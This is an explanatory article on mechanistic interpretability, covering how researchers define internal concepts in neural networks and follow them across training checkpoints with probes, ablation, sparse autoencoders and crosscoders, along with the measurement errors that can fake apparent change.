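# How neural networks form, merge and repurpose internal concepts during training

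## What counts as a concept inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a photograph. When researchers look inside a trained network, they often find internal states that respond to something recognisable, such as curves, plural nouns or the Python keyword `for`. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers study these states and try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of them have looked at finished networks. A smaller number follow the states through training to learn how they arise, when two of them become one, and what later training does with existing ones.

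Finding out when a concept forms requires a definition strict enough that a measurement could show the concept is absent.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its *weights* (the adjustable parameters), adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with the input. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of the network, which computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

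Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output to it. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field). In a transformer, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP block. OpenCoder-1.5B, a fairly small language model for code, has 24 layers with 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in total.

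Training uses a score called the *loss*. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in *nats*. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. *Gradient descent* calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. One update of the weights is a *training step*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and checkpoints make it possible to study a network's history. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compared 35 checkpoints from OpenCoder-1.5B's main training run, which reached two trillion tokens at about 4.2 million tokens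 per step.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. This includes the simplest case, in which a feature has its own neuron.

Suppose a layer outputs just two numbers, so that every activation is a point on a plane, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this noun is plural". The dot product of an activation with this direction, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results, measures how strongly the feature is present. The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading. The activation (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent. The first number is larger in the second activation, so anyone who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the feature was stronger there.

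With many features, the model says that an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the phrase's popularity in machine learning to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Only the step from strengths to activations has to be a plain sum; the strengths themselves can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways. One reason to expect linear representations, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in a single step, while a more complicated code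 would take several layers to decode.

The hypothesis is an approximation that sometimes fails. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear readouts as evidence for it, but they also list representations that no single direction describes well. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat some features as occupying several dimensions, for instance as points around a circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that a larger dot product does not always mean that the input has more of the property.

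Researchers also disagree about whether neurons or directions are the right unit. Inside an MLP block there is some reason to look at neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream offers no such reason, because rotating all its activations and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Even in MLP blocks, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field has moved towards directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" to mean directions, entries in dictionaries learned by a second network (a sparse autoencoder), and parts of circuits. It attributes this to real disagreement about the level of analysis. The choice of unit matters for claims about how a concept changes during training, since its neurons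 and its direction may change differently.

### Three directions in two dimensions

If two features have directions at right angles, reading one picks up nothing of the other. A plane has room for only two such directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap.

Three features can be represented by directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are *interference*, since those features are absent and their readings should be zero. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so applying it makes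 all three readings correct.

The scheme breaks down when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an input with none of them. The scheme still works for most inputs if the features have *sparsity*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one.

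Elhage and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. For a network without ReLU that has to squeeze features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The first sum is the price of leaving features out and the second is the price of interference. With three equally important features in a plane, leaving one out costs 1. The triangle costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so it isn't worth having. Add ReLU, and consider inputs with one feature at a time: negative interference is now free, and the triangle costs nothing. Training small networks bore this out. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when the features were always present. When each feature was absent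 80% of the time it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlaps in these networks can be much closer to zero than −0.5. The idea that large language models store their features this way is widely held but remains a hypothesis.

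### Three tests for an internal concept

Any direction in activation space gives some reading for every input, so a reading alone is little evidence that the direction represents a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they require a feature to both predict the concept and affect what the network does.

The first is that the property can be *read* from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a frozen network's activations. To test for tense, they run sentences through the network, train the probe to tell past from present, and check its accuracy on new sentences.

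The second test is whether the network *uses* the property. This requires an intervention, either removing the neurons or the direction (*ablation*) or swapping in activations from another input (*patching*), to see how the output changes. It also requires a control, because removing anything from a network tends to do some damage. Wilam removed the 5% of neurons that respond most to a Python construct and compared the result with removing a random 5%. Across the 16 constructs whose grammar helps determine a next token, the median extra loss at the end of training was 0.40 nats. The largest effect was for `try`, where the loss started at 0.088 nats and rose to 5.95 nats above the random control. The probability the model gave the right token fell from about 92% to well under 1%.

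The third test is whether the state covers *varied instances* rather than one surface form. A neuron that fires on the letters "dog" but ignores "hound" and "spaniel" detects a spelling. OpenCoder's vocabulary, for example, has separate tokens for `for` at the left margin and `for` after an indent, and their starting vectors are as unrelated as those of any random pair. If the network represents "start of a loop", the same neurons should respond to both tokens. By the last checkpoint, the overlap between the two sets of most responsive neurons was 59% of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. The loop concept therefore partly passes this test, which is probably the normal result.

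Philosophers have drawn up similar lists. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires that a representation carry information, be used, and be able to misrepresent. A plural feature that fired on "news" and made a model continue with "are" would meet the last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits misrepresentation, arguing that it does not explain anything by itself. The three tests here also omit it, although an error like the one with "news" would be good evidence of use. The tests are much less demanding than psychological theories of concepts.

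### A property that a probe can read and the network ignores

The tests disagree most clearly when a probe finds information that the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its first hidden neuron holds $i+j$, its second holds $i+j+k$ and its third holds $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second neuron affects the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first neuron recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but the output would still be 9 if that neuron were set to 0 or 1,000.

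Trained networks do something similar. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences, with 81.0% accuracy for one of the networks, compared with 50% for guessing. A network of the same design trained on mixed tenses scored 81.1%. Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy for the past-tense network dropped to 61.5%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, a probe could even detect a letter inserted at random into half of the training strings, though less accurately in smaller networks. Networks with spare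 capacity seem to retain a lot of information that their task doesn't require.

Tense passes the first test. It does fairly well on the third, because the probe was tested on verbs that were not used to train it. It appears to fail the second, since nothing in training rewarded the network for using it. This is an inference from the training data; Ravichander and colleagues did not remove tense from the activations to see what would change.

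*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with intervention in a network that counts objects in an image, which it processes as a grid of patches. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement changed the answer from one to two. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether the network uses the state being probed.

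Whether a network uses a feature can also be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Removing 16 features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's output far more than the shared ones did, but had only a small effect on the model's answers.

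Yonatan Belinkov describes the underlying problem in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A probe is a second model that researchers train separately, so its success shows that information is present in the first model but not that the first model uses it. Ablation has a different weakness. A network may hold the same information in two places and still be able to use one copy when the other is removed, so a null result from one ablation is weaker evidence than a large effect. Still, a property that a probe can read but that no intervention connects to behaviour counts here as readable information rather than an internal concept.

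### Kinds of change

A single measurement cannot show that a concept has changed. Each of the claims below needs at least two.

| Term | Meaning | The two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | A representation that passes the three tests comes to exist where there was none. | The tests at an earlier checkpoint, where they fail, and at a later one, where they succeed |
| Merging | Two distinct representations become the same one. | How similar the two are at an earlier checkpoint, and at a later one |
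| Splitting | One representation becomes two, with different triggers or effects. | The responses and effects at an earlier checkpoint, where they go together, and at a later one, where they come apart |
| Reuse | One representation serves several tasks, languages or kinds of input in the same network. | The effect of removing it on one task, and on another |
| Repurposing | An existing representation gets new triggers or new effects. | Its triggers and effects before the further training, and after it |
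| Drift | The neurons that carry a representation change while behaviour stays the same. | Which neurons carry it over time, and how well the network performs over the same period |

Unlike the other processes, reuse can be established from a single checkpoint. That checkpoint can't show whether the representation served one task first and acquired the others later, which would be repurposing. Merging is easy to confuse with superposition. The three directions in the triangle overlap, but each still has its own reading, so they haven't merged. Growing similarity isn't enough to establish merging either. Wilam found that the overlap between the neurons for the two `for` tokens rose from 44% to 59% of the possible maximum during training, and describes this as convergence without merging.

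Noise and mistaken identity can each distort any comparison between checkpoints. When Wilam measured the same checkpoint twice, with two sets of prompts drawn from one design, the two lists of most responsive neurons overlapped by only 84%, so a turnover of 16% between two checkpoints would not be evidence of change. Mistaken identity can arise because a feature's direction can rotate during further training. Barez and colleagues warn that methods for comparing two models may then report the rotated feature as a new one. Researchers therefore have to establish whether the earlier and later representations are the same before they can say that the network repurposed a concept (if they are) or formed a new one (if they are not).

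## How researchers find a concept and follow it through training

To follow a concept through training, researchers have to find its representation at one checkpoint and recognise it at another, where its direction may have rotated. Probes and ablation work when researchers already know which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate concepts without a list to start from, and crosscoders do the same for many checkpoints at once. All of these methods can show changes that never happened in the network, but researchers can at least partly correct most of the known errors.

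### Probes, ablation and attribution

To follow a known concept, researchers label a set of sentences (say, by whether the subject is plural), run them through every checkpoint and train a separate linear probe on each checkpoint's activations:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a(x)+b)}}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $p(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that the subject is plural. Plotting accuracy on new sentences against the training step shows when plurality became readable. Each checkpoint has its own $w$, so rotation of the feature between checkpoints doesn't by itself lower accuracy. For the same reason, the plot can't show whether early and late probes read the same representation.

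Ablation tests whether the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) score each prediction by $m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, then set a feature to zero. The resulting change in $m$ is the feature's *indirect effect*. Suppose that after "The teachers near the desk" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.1, so that $m = -2.08$. If removing a plural feature brings both probabilities to 0.4, $m$ rises to 0, and the indirect effect is 2.08.

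To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divide the size of this effect at one checkpoint by its sum over all the checkpoints being compared. In Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Each feature's shares add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so they show when the feature mattered most to the task, but not how much it mattered.

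Ablating features one at a time soon becomes too expensive. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, worked with up to 98,304 features, 32 checkpoints and 1,000 sentences per task, which would have meant about three billion separate runs. They used *attribution* instead, which estimates the effect of an ablation from a gradient:

$$\text{attr}_i = f_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

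In this formula, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $m$ is now a score that is higher when the model does better. The gradient is the change in $m$ per unit change in $f_i$, and one backward pass computes the gradient for every feature.

The estimate treats the network as linear, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose the score rises one for one with a feature up to a strength of 1 and is flat after that. At a strength of 3, the feature's gradient is zero, so its attribution is also zero, even though removing the feature would lower the score by 1. Ge and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual strength. In this example, the gradient is 1 at four of the ten points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

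The researchers then checked the ranking with real ablations. For subject-verb agreement, removing a few tens of top-ranked features destroyed the model's performance, keeping only those features restored it, and random features had far less effect. In a harder task, the model had to work out which of two named people received something. The top features were necessary but not sufficient for this task, since removing them still damaged performance but keeping only them did not restore it.

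### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a much longer list $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from that list. Each position in $f$ is a *latent*. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and all the columns together form the dictionary. For a model whose activations have 768 numbers, a dictionary might have 32,768 latents. In the standard version, training minimises

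$$L = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

while holding the decoder columns at length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, charges for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Without it, there would be countless equally good ways to rebuild the activations, most of them using thousands of latents at a time. With it, the cheapest solution describes each activation with a few latents, and if the network's own features are sparse, one hopes that these latents match them.

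The penalty also makes every feature strength come out too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. For a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1-\lambda/2$. Newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the limit across a batch, so that complicated inputs can use more. Barez and colleagues report common values of $k$ between 32 and 150. They also warn that latents that hardly ever fire can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

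### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Researchers could train one SAE per checkpoint, but latent number 512 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent number 512 in the next. A *crosscoder* avoids this by using one list of latents for all checkpoints. In the version that Ge and colleagues used, with $\theta$ standing for a checkpoint,

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}$$

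$$L = \sum_{\theta}\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert\big)$$

The encoder transforms the same token's activations from all checkpoints, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. This gives a single strength $f_i(x)$ for each latent. A separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared strengths. $\Omega$ is a penalty that increases with its argument.

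Since $f_i(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, only the decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}$ can differ between them. Suppose a plural latent has strength 1 on the word "dogs", and plurality moves the activation by 0 at the first checkpoint, 1 at the second and 2 at the third. The best reconstruction has decoder vectors of lengths 0, 1 and 2. A longer vector at the first checkpoint would add an error each time the latent fired and raise the penalty. The length of the vector, called the *decoder norm*, therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. The vectors can also point in different directions at different checkpoints, so a crosscoder can follow a feature as it rotates.

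The penalty also has to include the length of each decoder vector. If it depended only on $f_i$, training could make the strengths tiny and the decoder vectors very long, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 published checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. They took 20 of the 32 from before step 10,000, where they expected the most change. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder rebuilt the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. Repeating the analysis with only 16 checkpoints gave nearly the same trends at lower time resolution.

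They also tested the decoder norm against probes. For the features of a crosscoder with 6,144 latents, they trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. If the norm measures a feature's presence, probes should make larger errors where the norm is small. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

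This is good evidence that the norm tracks how readable most features are, though the spread means it is a much poorer guide for some. Because the labels came from the crosscoder's own latents, the check cannot show that a latent is a natural unit of the network. It also doesn't test the network's behaviour, so ablation is needed to show that the network uses the feature.

### Two answers to whether a feature is the same

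The main alternative to a crosscoder is to train separate dictionaries and match their latents afterwards. Researchers can compare the latents' decoder directions, but this fails if the feature has rotated. They can also run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate the latents' activations, which works even if the directions have changed. They commonly treat two latents as the same if the correlation is at least 0.7.

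Consider a sample of 100 words that contains 10 regular plurals such as "dogs", 10 irregular ones such as "mice" and 80 other words. At an early checkpoint, a network's plural feature has strength 1 on the regular plurals and 0 on everything else. At a late checkpoint, it has strength 1 on all 20 plurals. Separate dictionaries recover both versions perfectly. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{10\times 80 - 0\times 10}{\sqrt{10\times 90\times 20\times 80}} = \frac{800}{1200} \approx 0.67$$

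This is below 0.7, so the matching procedure counts an old feature that disappeared and a new one that formed.

If the crosscoder has only one latent for plurals, that latent fires on all 20 plurals, with a decoder norm of 1 at the late checkpoint. At the early checkpoint it should contribute 1 on half of those words and 0 on the other half, so the best compromise is a norm of 0.5. This looks like a single feature that doubled in strength, even though its strength on "dogs" never changed.

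With a second latent, the crosscoder can reconstruct perfectly with an L1 penalty no higher than before. One latent fires on regular plurals and has a norm of 1 at both checkpoints. The other fires on irregular plurals and has a norm of 0 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second. In this example, a single feature gained new triggers by construction, but the result looks like one unchanged feature and one new one. None of the three answers describes the change as a single feature gaining triggers. To see that, a researcher would have to check which words activate the feature at each checkpoint separately.

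Something similar happens in real crosscoders. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fire on long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly during training, and their periods did not overlap. Counting only the births and deaths of latents would therefore have recorded several new concepts. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at any checkpoint, but larger dictionaries had more latents for it in succession. Ge and colleagues suggest that the feature's triggers changed slightly over time, and they regard such cases as rare and confined mostly to latents that fire very often.

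### Random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

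Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

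The latents an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which is a serious problem for studying training. If researchers train one SAE on each of two identical checkpoints, using different seeds, more than half of the latents may appear to have changed. Using the same seed for both increases the overlap, but some of that overlap comes from the shared starting point. A crosscoder removes the need to match latents between checkpoints, but its dictionary also depends on the seed, so another run might split the same training history into different latents.

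### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary's latents also depend on its size. A latent for words beginning with "L" in a small dictionary may become two latents in a larger one, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. This *splitting* is often harmless, since both new latents are easy to understand. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error that is much harder to notice.

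In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the language model Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a latent that fires on words beginning with "S". It does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Instead, a latent for "short" in all its forms fires. Its direction contains a small "begins with S" component, and ablating this latent affected the model's ability to identify the first letter much more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed that component first, so the specific latent had absorbed part of the general one.

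The sparsity penalty causes this. For example, two features, "begins with S" and "short", might have perpendicular directions of length 1, with the second never occurring without the first. If each feature has its own latent, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction instead points along the sum of the two features, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone. The sum has length √2, so the latent needs a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41 with no loss in reconstruction, as long as the first latent is inactive on "short".

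Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption affected only that pair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average absorption rates in a broader sweep of dictionaries reached about 0.35 and increased with dictionary size and sparsity.

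Small dictionaries have the opposite fault. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by combining correlated features in one latent, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. If researchers train separate dictionaries on two checkpoints, any of these effects can look like a change in the network. In the later dictionary, hedging looks like concepts merging, and absorption looks like a concept losing some of its triggers.

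Features that occupy several dimensions pose another problem, because an SAE can use many latents to represent a single feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss even when there were dozens, each covering a short arc. In one simulation of this effect, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. They leave open whether the effect occurs in real networks. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape early on.

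### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued that these results are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. Most researchers had taken the results as evidence that SAE features are unstable. The paper assumes a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms from a large set, and the atoms' directions differ enough that their strengths can be recovered. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variety, any dictionary smaller than the set of atoms that describes all activations exactly must use at least $2K$ latents for some inputs.

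For example, separate latents for "tree" and "pavement" are better overall than a single latent for "tree beside a pavement". The combined latent saves one latent whenever the two occur together, but describing a tree in a field then takes the combined latent plus a correction that removes the pavement.

Real SAEs are too small to hold all atoms and rebuild activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a *recovery principle*. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all atoms less common than the $m$ most common ones. A dictionary with $m$ latents whose loss is close enough to the best possible recovers atom $i$ if

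$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Larger dictionaries should therefore contain the common atoms of the smaller ones and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of $m$. A dictionary must be four times as large to guarantee twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this.

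Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- Features of small dictionaries should survive in all larger ones. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% had a match in every larger dictionary for one model and 69.4% for the other. When they matched by activation correlation, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
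- General features that vanish through splitting should come back in still larger dictionaries. For words beginning with "a", the best latent in a 512-latent dictionary fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In a 2,048-latent dictionary this fell to 24%, because narrower latents had taken over, and at 131,072 latents it was back at 95%.

The dip in the third test disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones. This suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues were more pessimistic and expected that no choice of size or sparsity would be enough to prevent absorption.

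The 70% in the first test is compatible with the 30% of Paulo and Belrose. The 70% refers to the latents of a small dictionary, which should be the most common features according to the theory, while the 30% covers all the latents of a large one. Peng and colleagues also used an easier criterion, since a match in direction or in activation was enough. Both results would follow if common features reappear reliably and rare ones appear in some dictionaries but not others. Paulo and Belrose's data on frequency are mixed. The latents that fired most often were shared across all seeds and the rarest were not, but quite a few orphans also fired often.

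The tests and the theorem each have a larger limitation. Both models tested are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, where most studies of training look, as a next step. The theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but none of the 200 runs recovered all the features. Many of those features were nested inside others, which is the difficult case. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise finds that dictionary learning extracts sparse, independent features stably, and derives splitting and absorption from the relations between features.

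If the theory is right, common features are the safest to follow through training, and the appearance of a rare latent at a late checkpoint means little until the latent also appears with other seeds.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain each latent from examples, then measured how well a language model could use that explanation to tell where the latent fires. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Only a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance.

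Language probably accounts for much of this. Each word is absent from most texts, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may pass this structure on. But latents in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The gap in scores was also wider for small models than for large ones.

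An understandable latent at step 1,000 therefore doesn't prove that a concept has formed by then. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, and the step 0 checkpoint is an ideal one for studying training. Using crosscoders, Ge and colleagues found many features that exist from the start. A latent that fires on one token would also fail the requirement that a concept cover varied instances, and a network with random weights has no competent behaviour for the latent to support.

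### Shared features that look new

Crosscoders have an error of their own, which matters a great deal for claims about new concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and traced two forms of this error to the L1 penalty.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. If a feature occurs alone and has true strength $s$ at some checkpoint, the L1 penalty reduces its contribution there to $s-\lambda/2$, or to zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature has strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over four checkpoints. The crosscoder gives it 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so a feature that was there from the beginning appears to form at the third checkpoint, and more suddenly than it did.

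The second is *latent decoupling*. If two models represent a concept with equal strength, a crosscoder can use one latent with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can also use two latents that always activate together, each with a decoder vector of length 1 in only one of the models. The reconstruction and penalty are the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. If the crosscoder uses two latents, a researcher reading the dictionary sees one concept that disappeared and another that appeared, even though both models represent the same concept.

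To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues took each latent that seemed to exist only in the chat model and calculated the multiple $\beta$ of it that best helps rebuild the base model's activations. They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model, which gives a ratio near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a shared one. The ratio reveals shrinkage when calculated on what the crosscoder failed to rebuild in the base model, and decoupling when calculated on what it did rebuild. Many of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly new latents had ratios typical of shared features. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, where the total number of active latents is fixed and activating a second one leaves room for one fewer elsewhere, the new latents showed almost no sign of either problem.

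The checkpoint studies are vulnerable to shrinkage to different degrees. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty. Their measure of indirect effect doesn't correct for shrinkage, because ablating a latent whose decoder vector has length zero changes nothing. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features but applies almost in full to weak ones. Features in both studies could therefore have started to form somewhat earlier and more gradually than the decoder norms suggest. The ratio test would show whether this is true of a given feature.

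### Noise baselines and the tools in late 2026

A *noise baseline* shows how much change a method finds when nothing has changed. Wilam's repeated measurement of one checkpoint is an example. For separate dictionaries, researchers can get a baseline by training two on the same checkpoint with different seeds. Suppose these two match on 42% of their latents, and dictionaries from two different checkpoints match on 38%. Without the baseline, 62% of the features would appear to have turned over, but the match rate is only 4 percentage points below the baseline, and that difference might be within the variation between pairs of seeds. A random network provides the baseline for interpretability scores, and a random ablation provides it for causal effects.

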